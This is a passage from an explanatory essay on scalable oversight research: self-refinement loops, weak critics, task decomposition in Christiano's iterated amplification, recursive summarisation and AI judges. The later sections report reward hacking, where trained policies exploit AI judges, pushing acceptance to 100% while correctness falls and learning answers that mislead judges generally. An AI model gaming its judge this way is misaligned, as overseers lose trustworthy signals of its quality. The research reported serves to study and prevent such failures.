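Early results looked very good. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model criticised and revised each of its answers up to four times. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. When people or GPT-4 compared dialogue responses written by GPT-4, they preferred the refined version 74.6% of the time and the original 25.4%. The first revision usually brought the largest gain. On a test of making programs faster, the score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one revision and to 28.8 after three.

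The quality of the feedback mattered more on some tasks than on others. On rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment, the score was 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general feedback and 0 with no feedback. On speeding up programs, the scores with specific feedback and with none differed by less than three points.

Maths was the exception, with GPT-4 rising only from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 not improving at all. The models rarely found their own mistakes, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. Scores rose by more than five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong. Madaan and colleagues had therefore already found the method's weak point, although their headline figures came mostly from style and preference tasks.

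Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested that weak point by asking models to review their answers to reasoning questions and try again, with no outside information. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one revision and 89.0% after two. On commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that test often look somewhat relevant, and the request to reconsider seems to have pushed the model towards them.

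Some earlier studies had reported large gains on the same questions. Huang and colleagues found that those studies used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which is equivalent to supplying a perfect judge in the worked example. The model therefore never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the commonsense questions.

Huang and colleagues raised two further problems with any claim that a loop beats a single call. The first is that the starting prompt may be weak. In a Self-Refine task that asked for text containing a list of given concepts, the feedback prompt explained the requirements more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and revision lowered this to 75.1. The second problem is that a loop uses more responses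 than a single call, so it should be compared with other methods that use the same number. Copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other's maths answers reached 83.0% with nine responses in total, while taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2%. Majority voting could also serve as an Amplify step, at least where answers are short enough to count.

### How later models compare

Newer models are better at correcting their own answers than those of 2023, but the gains vary by task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and versions of Gemini. One task, which is hard to solve but easy to check, was to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula came out true. Self-correction raised Haiku's score on it from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Haiku changed no right answers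 to wrong ones. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, its score fell from 35.0% to 34.5%, because it changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

On that reasoning benchmark, revision helped most on the parts whose answers two AI judges had rated easy to verify. Gemini Pro, the strongest model tested, improved on every task, but usually by only one or two points. On expert-level exam questions, revision fixed 10.6% of all its answers and broke 9.3%, raising its accuracy from 34.2% to 35.4%. At those rates, Yang and colleagues' formula gives a ceiling of about 37%.

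The strongest model may gain little from revision because a single call already includes much of the checking that a separate revision used to add. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them before finishing the same answer. The errors that survive may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did.

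Zhang found more mixed results in 29 open-weight models. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The worst results were on yes-or-no questions about a passage, where 20 of 28 models lost accuracy. On that task, instructions that pushed the model harder to change its answer caused more new errors than corrections.

A model's average score can rise even when revision breaks many of its correct answers. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gained 25.5 points on school maths problems by fixing 381 answers, but it broke 44, which was 19% of those it had got right. Developers who trained on all of its revisions would therefore train on new errors as well as corrections. Zhang tried to reduce the damage with a small classifier that used only the first answer to decide whether to ask for a revision. One model's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell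 from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% with the classifier. For another model and task, the classifier blocked every revision, which prevented a gain of 28 points. Training the classifier also requires questions with known answers. Some of the records behind these results are incomplete, so Zhang treats the classifier's gains as exploratory.

### Can a weaker model be the critic?

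In Christiano's scheme, the overseer may know less than the model it trains. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this idea in which a weak model only has to suggest a useful direction for revision, without having to solve the problem or decide which answer is right.

The strong model answers, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The researchers used three benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions about things such as length and format, and the third benchmark is 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The strong model was Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters on GPQA Diamond and IFEval, and Qwen3 with 8 billion on AIME. The weak model came from the same family as the strong one and had 3.8 billion parameters for Phi-4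 and 1.7 billion for Qwen3. In the table, pass@1 is the accuracy of one final answer, and pass@16 is the share of questions for which at least one of sixteen final answers is right.

| Benchmark | Strong model alone, pass@1 | With weak critic, pass@1 | Strong model alone, pass@16 | With weak critic, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.51 | 51.99 | 83.84 | 90.40 |
| IFEval | 61.61 | 72.11 | 77.82 | 90.76 |
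| AIME | 71.67 | 75.00 | 86.67 | 90.00 |

Pass@1 improves on all three benchmarks, but only the IFEval gain is large. The gain is two problems out of 60 on AIME and about three questions out of 198 on GPQA Diamond. The AIME critic solved only 40% of the problems by itself, so a critic can apparently help a model that is much better at the task.

To test the effect of critique quality, Jin and colleagues chose one critique for each question and reused it for all the strong model's answers. The "best" critiques had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" had done the reverse. On GPQA Diamond, with sixteen answers per question, the strong model scored 92.42% with the best critiques, 87.37% with random ones and 83.33% with the worst, which was just below its score without a critic. On IFEval, it scored 87.99% even with the worst critiques, about ten points more than it did alone.

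Given that last figure, much of the gain on IFEval may come from the second attempt rather than the critic's advice. The published comparison doesn't test this because it doesn't include a strong model that revises without a critique. Constitutional AI compared revision with and without critiques, and found that critiques made no noticeable difference for large models.

The extra computation also matters, since each revised answer takes two calls to the strong model and one to the critic. If the strong model uses its two calls to write two separate answers instead, at least one is right on 62.12% of GPQA Diamond questions and 81.67% of AIME problems, well above the figures for one revised answer. This comparison favours the separate answers, because someone would still have to pick the right one. Even so, one revised answer does better on IFEval, at 72.11% against 67.99%.

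### Training on the weak critic's advice

Jin and colleagues then used self-distillation to build the benefit of the critiques into strong models, training each model to give the same probabilities without seeing a critique as it gives when it sees one. Before each pass through the training data, the current model writes eight new answers to each prompt and the weak model criticises them, so the critiques stay relevant to the mistakes the strong model currently makes.

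For instruction following, they again used Phi-4 and a critic from the same family. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74%, and was still 68.69% at the last measurement. For science questions, they trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 129 questions and tested it on 121 others. Average accuracy rose from 38.22% to 42.67% after the sixth pass, then fell to 39.26% after the tenth. The share of questions with at least one right answer in eight attempts peaked at 76.86% after the tenth pass, so the two headline figures for science come from different versions of the model.

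The IFEval result is good evidence that distillation can keep part of the benefit of critique and revision. Jin and colleagues describe it as an alignment result, but following formatting instructions is a narrow part of alignment, and a model could do it perfectly without sharing any of its overseer's aims. The science result is much weaker evidence, since almost all of the gain in average accuracy had disappeared by the end.

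The training also depends on a check of correctness that the weak critic doesn't supply. Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if it was relevant and useful as guidance and the revised answer was correct. Checking correctness requires an answer key or a program that tests the result, so the method relies on an external objective, as expert iteration does. The researchers present their method as a way to supervise models when reliable labels are unavailable, but their experiments show only that it works when a reliable check filters the critiques. For a question such as which transit system a city should build, developers would have to replace that check with a judge.

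### Feedback from a formal checker

One way to get more reliable feedback is to hand part of the judging to a program. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools. A language model turns the user's request into precise conditions and extracts the relevant facts from the agent's record. A theorem prover then checks whether the facts satisfy the conditions.

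In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The trip is within budget, but the hotel booking starts a day too early, and the checker reports which condition failed. An AI judge that reads the whole record might miss the one-day difference.

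Zhou and colleagues gave this feedback to agents and let them try again three times, on tasks that test for unsafe behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% when the feedback included conditions in Dafny, a language for writing programs that a computer can verify. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 30.8% to 49.4%, and one with 14 billion rose from 34.3% to 74.2%. Claude's score fell when the feedback came from an AI judge with no special structure. It rose to 85.5% with a judge that reasoned step by step and to 83.5% with one that saw worked examples, although Zhou and colleagues write in the introduction that none of these AI judges gave any improvement.

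These scores measure agreement with the majority vote of three AI models, one of them Claude Opus 4.5, on which behaviour counted as safe. A score of 99.8% may therefore partly reflect agreement among models that share the same blind spots. The theorem prover proves only that the verdict follows from the extracted facts. A language model still chose the conditions and extracted most of the facts that call for interpretation.

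FormalJudge did not train the agents on the improved attempts, so it covers only the Amplify half of the loop. Its results fit the pattern in the other experiments, where precise feedback about a checkable requirement helps far more than a general request to do better. It is harder to see how to write checkable requirements for an email that should sound firm without being rude.

### Improvements that are only luck

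A loop can also appear to beat a single call because of how developers measure it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied systems that propose a change to themselves, test it on a small set of questions and keep it if the score goes up. The models rewrote their own prompts, while their parameters stayed fixed.

With 16 test questions, one more correct answer raises the score by more than six points. If a model writes four new versions of its instructions and keeps the one with the best score, it tends to pick one whose score was partly luck. The measured gain is then too high on average, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

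In experiments planned in advance, the final score on the 16 selection questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 selection questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The first rewrite of a very short instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements. In one later test, a newer Qwen model started from an instruction that was already good. In loops with 16 selection questions, the average score on those questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on the separate questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

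Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, such as requiring the winner to succeed again on a second set of questions. None reliably improved the final result over a whole run. Larger selection sets produced better instructions on one task but not on another.

The results don't transfer directly to judge-and-refine distillation, which changes the model's parameters and usually makes a separate decision for each of thousands of prompts. The judge's random errors then dilute the training data, as in the worked example, but don't necessarily inflate a reported score. The winner's curse applies again when developers choose the best of several trained models, or the best round, and report the score they used to choose it. Jin and colleagues' peak on the science questions is the highest of ten results on the same 121 questions, so it probably overstates the real gain.

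Hu and Tang correct for this by scoring the starting and final versions on questions not used in the selection. With 64 such questions, the average bias disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about six points. Most of Gemini Pro's gains from revising its answers were smaller than that, so a developer would need several hundred fresh questions to tell whether a loop had produced gains that small.

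## What is lost when revision replaces breaking a problem into parts?

A reviser gets the same question as the model that wrote the first draft. In Christiano's scheme, a coordinator gives each copy of the model a smaller question, so no copy has to answer the whole one. Replacing splitting with revision removes a way to reach answers that the model can't produce or check all at once. It also removes the questions small enough for a person to supervise. But splitting causes mistakes when the parts depend on each other, as they do in a novel.

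### Why split the question?

*Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (OpenAI, 2018) assumes that people who can't do or judge a whole task can still identify its smaller components and do very small pieces of it. For example, a person could split the task of defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. After enough splitting, the person may only have to judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

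The coordinator doesn't have to read everything either. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. Answering requires understanding the whole document, but the human, H, may be able to choose useful subquestions without that understanding, looking at short passages when needed and leaving the rest to the copies. H can then supervise a task whose input is too long for any person to read.

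One of the 2018 puzzles shows why smaller questions help. A permutation σ sends each of 64 items to a new place, and the task is to say where item x ends up after 32 moves. The coordinator asks where x is after 16 moves, then where another 16 moves lead from there:

σ³²(x) = σ¹⁶(σ¹⁶(x))

A model that can follow 16 moves can therefore supply training answers for 32. A reviser would get a proposed answer for 32 moves and have to say whether it is right. Unless it splits the problem itself, it has to work out σ³²(x) in one step, which the model can't yet do.

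The same applies to less formal work. Suppose the tenant in the earlier example attaches the lease, which requires repair requests to go to a managing agent. If the model overlooks this when drafting the email, a critic with the same parameters and the same request may overlook it too. A coordinator who asks separately about the lease's repair terms has one copy of the model look for them. A good critic might also check those terms, but the loop doesn't require it to.

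### Humans consulting HCH

In Christiano's scheme, the group of people that each new model imitates forms a tree, which gains a level every round. Each person passes subquestions to people on the level below.

Christiano calls the ideal version of this tree HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". It is a machine that answers each question exactly as a person would if that person could consult the same machine. He proposed it as a precise stand-in for a person's considered judgement. The hope is that many people, each thinking briefly, can together do as well as one person thinking for a very long time, but Christiano didn't claim to know that they can. He also saw a tension between ability and safety, because making the person at each node more guarded limits what the tree can do but makes it more likely to reflect that person's interests.

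Training performs one split at a time, and copies of the latest model answer the resulting subquestions directly, so nobody runs the whole tree of subquestions. Christiano and colleagues also stop splitting questions once training ends, so the finished model answers in a single call.

Repeated revision produces a chain of revised answers instead of a tree of subproblems, with no person involved at any step. Improvement tends to stop early in the chain. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), refining whole answers to competition maths problems raised one model's score from 54% to 60%, but gains usually levelled off by the second or third pass.

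*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) mathematically compares what the two approaches can compute when a model can read only s tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. A model that keeps all its work in one sequence can solve only problems that need at most about s units of memory, even if it regularly summarises and deletes old text. A model that calls itself on subproblems, each in a fresh context, can solve any problem whose running time is exponential in s. A single level of such calls only matches the best single-sequence method, so the extra power comes from nesting calls many levels deep.

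A judge-and-refine loop that passes on only the question and the current draft is a single-sequence method in this sense. The theorem therefore favours the tree for problems that outgrow the model's context, but it gives no reason to avoid revision for short texts such as an email. The theorem shows what is possible in principle, but the tree may need exponentially many levels, and the proof constructs a model that makes no mistakes.

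### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues used five kinds of puzzle: following a permutation, evaluating a variable defined through a list of 64 assignments, adding up a function over all inputs matching a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding the root of a tree. A hard-coded program took H's place and split each question. When it asked for a basic fact, such as where the permutation σ sends one item, it automatically received the correct answer. The model answered all other subquestions. The puzzles started small and grew as the model learned to predict the team's answers.

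The model learned the tasks almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It used about twice the computation per question but needed far fewer examples. For all five tasks, distillation avoided the inefficiency of running the decompositions as ordinary recursive programs.

Mistakes build up in such a tree because a right answer at one level depends on several right answers below. If two subanswers are each independently right 99% of the time, both are right about 98% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw this effect in the permutation task, where accuracy fell slightly with each level.

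Splitting a problem into parts can be combined with comparing attempts. The program for the shortest-path puzzle splits the problem, but it also has a step that resembles refining and judging. It queries the model for the first point on the route, then gets an alternative by querying again or by picking a neighbouring point at random. If both are possible next steps, it queries the model about distances and keeps the closer one.

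Christiano and colleagues listed four simplifications:

1. A program replaced the human, so the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks or whether a model can learn messy human ways of splitting them.
2. The correct answers were computable, whereas the method is meant for tasks where they aren't.
3. The model learned by imitation, without a learned reward function.
4. The starting set of questions already covered the subquestions that the program would ask. For realistic tasks, developers would have to construct such a set.

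The first two leave language and values untested. A question about σ means the same thing in any context, and a fixed rule combines the subanswers. But whether one transit system is "more useful" than another depends on who will use it, and a person has to decide how much extra cost that usefulness justifies. The puzzles show that training can be stable without anyone supplying final answers, but not that a model picks up H's values from the way H combines subanswers, because the program had no values to pass on.

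Christiano and colleagues defend splitting real tasks by pointing to human organisations, which often outperform individuals. Copies of a model should be easier to organise than people, since they can work one after another and don't have office politics or competing interests. The analogy is reasonable, but organisations also lose information between departments.

### Summarising novels in pieces

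*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), by Wu, Ouyang and colleagues including Christiano, came much closer to a real language task. The models, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the training books averaged over 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. To help it follow the story, the model also saw earlier summaries from the same level.

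During training, people wrote a summary or chose the better of two model summaries for a sample of nodes. They judged the summaries only against the text at that node, so they didn't have to read the book. If the book hadn't been split into parts, each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much to collect.

Wu and colleagues trained a single model for all levels on these human demonstrations and choices. They did not use the output of the full tree to train a model to summarise a whole book in one call, which is the distillation that Christiano's scheme calls for. Doing so would have needed a much larger context and saved little computation. The finished model summarises new books without human involvement.

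For the test, people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, but on average they were far worse than summaries written by people. Summaries of whole books were also rated lower than the output of any separate step, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary.

Splitting the book into passages caused some mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expected similar trouble with mystery novels, where an early detail becomes important only later, and with a slow build-up of love or resentment, where each sign is too minor for a chapter summary. A better way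 of splitting the book might not help with the slow build-up.

A tree of summaries makes mistakes easier to trace. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can often follow it down through the levels to the original passage. A summary produced by revision has no record of its sources unless the developers ask for one.

### Critiques of critiques

Another way to make supervision easier is to keep the question whole and add levels of criticism. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that judging a critique is easier than writing one, much as checking an answer can be easier than finding it. In its method, a first-level critic reads two answers to a question and gives its own answer with reasons. A second-level critic reads two of these critiques, and a third-level critic reads two from the second level. Every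 critic also sees the full question and everything written at the levels below.

The method worked fairly well for people. On 64 school maths questions, 32 participants averaged 66.3% when answering directly, 82.5% as critics and 90.6% as second-level critics. Because higher levels take more total work, Wen and colleagues also measured majority votes that took the same effort. A vote among ordinary critiques reached 86.6% on the maths questions. Across all five kinds of test, second-level criticism scored zero to four points higher than these votes, and a single question was worth 1.6 points.

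People also used the method to supervise a model that was better at the task. On harder maths questions, they scored 43.8% alone, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.3%. People who read two of the model's answers scored 68.8%, and those who read its critiques scored 70.3%. With one more level of critique, their accuracy fell to 65.6%.

Models did much worse when criticising their own work, and most improved little or not at all on their first answers. Their blind spots also carried over into their critiques. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time after criticising two wrong ones, and a Gemma model with 9 billion did so 13.6% of the time. These rates are low partly because questions that a model gets wrong twice are harder than average. But a loop that repeats the whole question helps little on these questions, while splitting them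 into parts would at least give the model different questions to answer.

Wen and colleagues did not train any model on the results. In the experiments on supervising AI, a person stays at the top and reads only the last level of the model's work. No person takes part in the experiments where models criticise themselves.

### Models that split their own input

Since late 2025, some researchers have let the model do the splitting. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long input outside the model and at first give the model little more than the input's length and opening words. The model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, calls a model on each piece and collects the results. In their main tests with GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini processed the pieces.

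This helped most when the answer depended on nearly every part of the input. On a task about pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone, 58.0 with one level of calls, and 76.0 when allowed three. A weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, often wrote faulty code, and deeper levels spread its errors. On a related task that required labelling every entry, its score fell from 48.0 with one level to 32.0 with three.

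How a problem was divided also mattered. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made of connected subproblems, with and without hints about how to divide them. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Setup | Overall | Maths | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive, no hints | 50.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
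| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the model did far worse in maths and computer science when it split problems into parts than when it didn't. With hints, it did better by splitting them. The hints fill part of the role that Christiano gave to H, although H would decide how to split each question as it came up. The gains in logic and chess may come as much from running code as from splitting problems.

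No person works at the nodes of a recursive language model. The original method also involves no training, but Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 records of a larger model splitting tasks, and its scores rose by a median of 28%. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model's coordinating role on short tasks, and the model then did well on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. For harder work, they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on about 9,500 records from artificial tasks, mostly of coordinating. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 46.1 to 58.5.

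This work brings decomposition back, but its distillation keeps the hierarchy that Christiano would discard. The model learns to split tasks well and still makes many calls to answer a question. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out how to divide each kind of task and designed the artificial practice tasks, and GPT-5-mini helped decide which records to keep, so the decomposition doesn't carry human judgement into training as it was meant to.

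### When it is better to see the whole

Christiano and colleagues accept that solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. Revision avoids that inefficiency. The tone of the tenant's email, for instance, depends on all its sentences together. A copy given only the paragraph with the repair date couldn't judge whether the whole email was rude.

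Longer context windows have also removed one of the original reasons to split a text. GPT-5 can read 272,000 tokens, enough for many of the novels that Wu and colleagues had to cut up. A model that reads a whole chapter should handle the invitation to dance correctly. But it may still read long texts badly, as GPT-5's score on the list of pairs shows.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found that splitting can hurt a model that handles the whole input well. On a task that required labelling every entry, Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 86.6% alone, 60.0% with one level of calls and 55.0% with two. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1% with one level, but the 0% is misleading because the model had found the answers and given them in the wrong format. Wang tested only 20 questions per condition, once each, so the exact figures are uncertain. The harm was still clear on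 a simple search task, where DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds alone and 344.5 seconds with two levels, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 70%.

### Does long reasoning split problems by itself?

Current models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and they can divide the problem into parts as they go. If they do this well, a reviser with enough space to reason at length might recover much of the benefit of explicit decomposition.

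*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training two kinds of small model from scratch to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. Both learned from the same worked solutions, which divided each expression into subproblems. At each step, one kind was given the whole solution so far, while the other was given only the current subproblem and the answers returned to it.

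On new problems of familiar length, the model that saw everything and the one that saw only isolated subproblems were both right at least 99.6% of the time. When the worked solution was 25% to 50% longer than any in training, the first model fell to 24.5%, while the second stayed at 99.3%. On solutions more than five times as long, the scores were 9.7% and 76.4%. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts that a model can learn when it sees the whole solution. For example, if an earlier result happens to equal the final answer in the training problems, the model learns to copy it, which a model that never sees the earlier result can't do.

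Reasoning in a single context can therefore include decomposition and work just as well on familiar problems. Separate contexts help when problems are longer than those in training, and iterated amplification deliberately creates this situation in every round. However, these results came from tiny models doing arithmetic, where a subproblem contains everything needed to solve it. In a novel, the text outside a passage may be a distraction, or it may be the only sign that the question was about a dance.

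Larger models don't necessarily use separate contexts well when prompted to. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab gave their 27-billion-parameter model chains of four tasks, each of which unlocked the next. By default, the model worked through them in one long context and completed 55.2% of the chains. When the prompt suggested passing the remaining tasks to a fresh copy after each one, it completed 47.2%. After training on examples of this, it completed 77.5%.

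## Can an AI judge do the job of the overseer?

An AI judge can do much of the overseer's job when it has a correct answer to compare with, or when mistakes are easier to confirm than to find, as in a mathematical proof. On more subjective tasks, a policy trained against a fixed judge of similar ability may improve a little and then start to exploit the judge's mistakes. Updating the judge during training can prevent this, but in the most detailed experiment so far, the updates came from a stronger AI model, not a person.

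### What the scheme asks of an overseer

Christiano's argument requires an overseer with three properties. It has to understand the task better than the model it trains, or it will reward mistakes it can't see. It has to judge by human values, because the new model learns its aims from the overseer's decisions. And it has to improve as the model does, since an overseer clever enough to train A[1] may not be clever enough to train A[5].

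In the original scheme, the team Amplify(H, A[n]) is supposed to have all three properties. H and many copies of A[n] together know more than one copy, H supplies the values, and the team improves whenever the copies do. An AI judge may have some of these properties without the others. A large model may understand a task well but misjudge what users want. A judge trained on human preferences may judge that well today but stay the same while the policy changes.

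Developers mostly use one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Understands the task better than the policy | Improves with the policy | Where human judgement usually enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stronger judge | Yes, at first | No | Preference labels behind the judge's training, written instructions |
| Fixed judge of similar strength | Slightly or not at all | No | Written principles or a rubric |
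| Policy that judges itself | Only if judging is easier than answering | Possibly | A small set of human labels at the start |
| Judge refreshed by an expert | As long as the expert does | Yes, up to the expert's level | The expert's critiques or labels in each round |

Constitutional AI, for example, uses written principles to judge harm. Developers can also give any of these judges a correct answer for comparison.

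A rubric is a list of criteria with weights. In the version described by *EvoRubrics* (2026), a judge decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion, and then

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

Undesirable features have negative weights. For the tenant's email to the landlord, a rubric might give 3 points for stating the fault and the day, 2 for asking for a repair date, and −1 for repeated apologies. The first draft, which mainly apologises, scores −1 ÷ 5, or −0.2, and the revision scores 5 ÷ 5, or 1. Once all of the policy's emails score 1, their scores no longer show which are better.

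### Training against a fixed judge

If a judge gives some wrong answers high scores, training makes those answers more common. At some point the true quality of the answers may start to fall while the judge's scores keep rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Wang (2026) studied this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* using school maths problems, whose answers a program can check. The judges saw only the problem and the proposed solution. The table shows the results of training a Qwen policy with 0.5 billion parameters for 150 steps with four different judges, all larger than the policy. Both measures use problems outside the training data.

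| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The largest judge prevented a decline, but the policy didn't learn any more maths from it. The judge also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers as training went on. At a threshold that initially accepted 80% of right answers, it accepted 16% of wrong ones before training and 47% towards the end. Many of these wrong answers were fluent and nearly right. In one, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

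Wang also repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters then gained about five points on new problems, which it had not done with any judge. The smaller policy still made no detectable gain. The judge therefore doesn't explain that policy's lack of progress, although it does explain the large declines.

It isn't clear whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the policy matters more. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Its remedy is to have a second model criticise the solution and let the first model reply before the judge decides. In Wang's experiments, policies exploited the more accurate judges less deeply, but in two planned comparisons the judge with the larger lead was exploited sooner. Twelve pairs of judge and policy are too few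 to separate the two explanations.

A judge that reasons before it decides is harder to exploit, though not necessarily safer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) treated the preferences of gpt-oss-120b, a large OpenAI model, as correct and trained smaller judges on them. Policies easily exploited the judges that didn't reason. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well even with the large model, but they did it by learning to write answers that mislead AI judges in general, including the judge in a popular benchmark. This weakens any result that relies on an AI judge for the final evaluation, including most of the win rates below.

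Testing a judge in advance gives only limited protection. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its prompt on a small set of software projects until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of projects, it agreed 51.9% of the time. Even a large test set may contain none of the answers a policy later learns to write. *EvoRS* (2026) therefore recommends testing judges on answers produced during training.

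A policy does not always learn to exploit its judge. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) trained models on factual questions and compared several AI judges with human annotators on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. No judge accepted an answer that the annotators considered wrong. The judges followed the method of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in which the judge sees the known answer. Checking whether two names match is much easier than checking a solution, and leaves a policy little to exploit.

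### Giving the judge a good answer

Most requests don't have a single correct answer, but a judge can still compare two candidate answers against a reference, an answer already known to be good. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight judges on five sets of human preferences, with GPT-4o writing most of the references. The judges agreed with people 72.3% of the time with a standard prompt and no reference, and 79.1% with a reference and instructions on how to use it. A reference without detailed instructions helped much less.

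Weak judges gained the most from references. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, although a better prompt without a reference had already brought it to 72.3%. Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. The strongest judges could also benefit, but only from references edited by people.

Shi and colleagues then trained two models that judged their own answers. They first fine-tuned each model on 60,000 reference answers that DeepSeek-V3 produced for about $40. Each model wrote five new answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs, with the reference answer in view. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer its best answer to its worst. The table shows how often the Llama model beat GPT-4 on two benchmarks that use AI judges.

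| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0% | 27.1% |
| Fine-tuned on references | 53.9% | 42.2% |
| Then judged itself without references | 67.5% | 53.8% |
| Then judged itself with references | 73.1% | 58.7% |

The references added about five points to self-judging, but fine-tuning on them had already added 29 and 15 points. Much of the improvement is therefore ordinary distillation from a stronger model. The references also reflect DeepSeek-V3's values, unless a person writes or checks them. They helped most in coding and maths, and less consistently on creative tasks. There are many ways to write a firm and polite email, so a judge that looks for similarity to one good email may reject another that is just as good.

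### A policy that judges itself

A policy that acts as its own judge might get better at judging as it gets better at writing, which would meet the requirement that the overseer improve with the learner. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built an early loop of this kind in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 good answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept its evaluations only when they matched the human ranking.

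The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of 5 three times. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores and trained the model on these preference pairs with DPO. They then repeated the process with the new model. They count three iterations, but the first used only the starting data, so only two iterations trained the model on its own judgements.

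GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9%, 15.4% and 20.4% of the time across successive versions. In a small comparison, the researchers also preferred the later versions. The gains were small in maths and reasoning, and the researchers did not evaluate safety.

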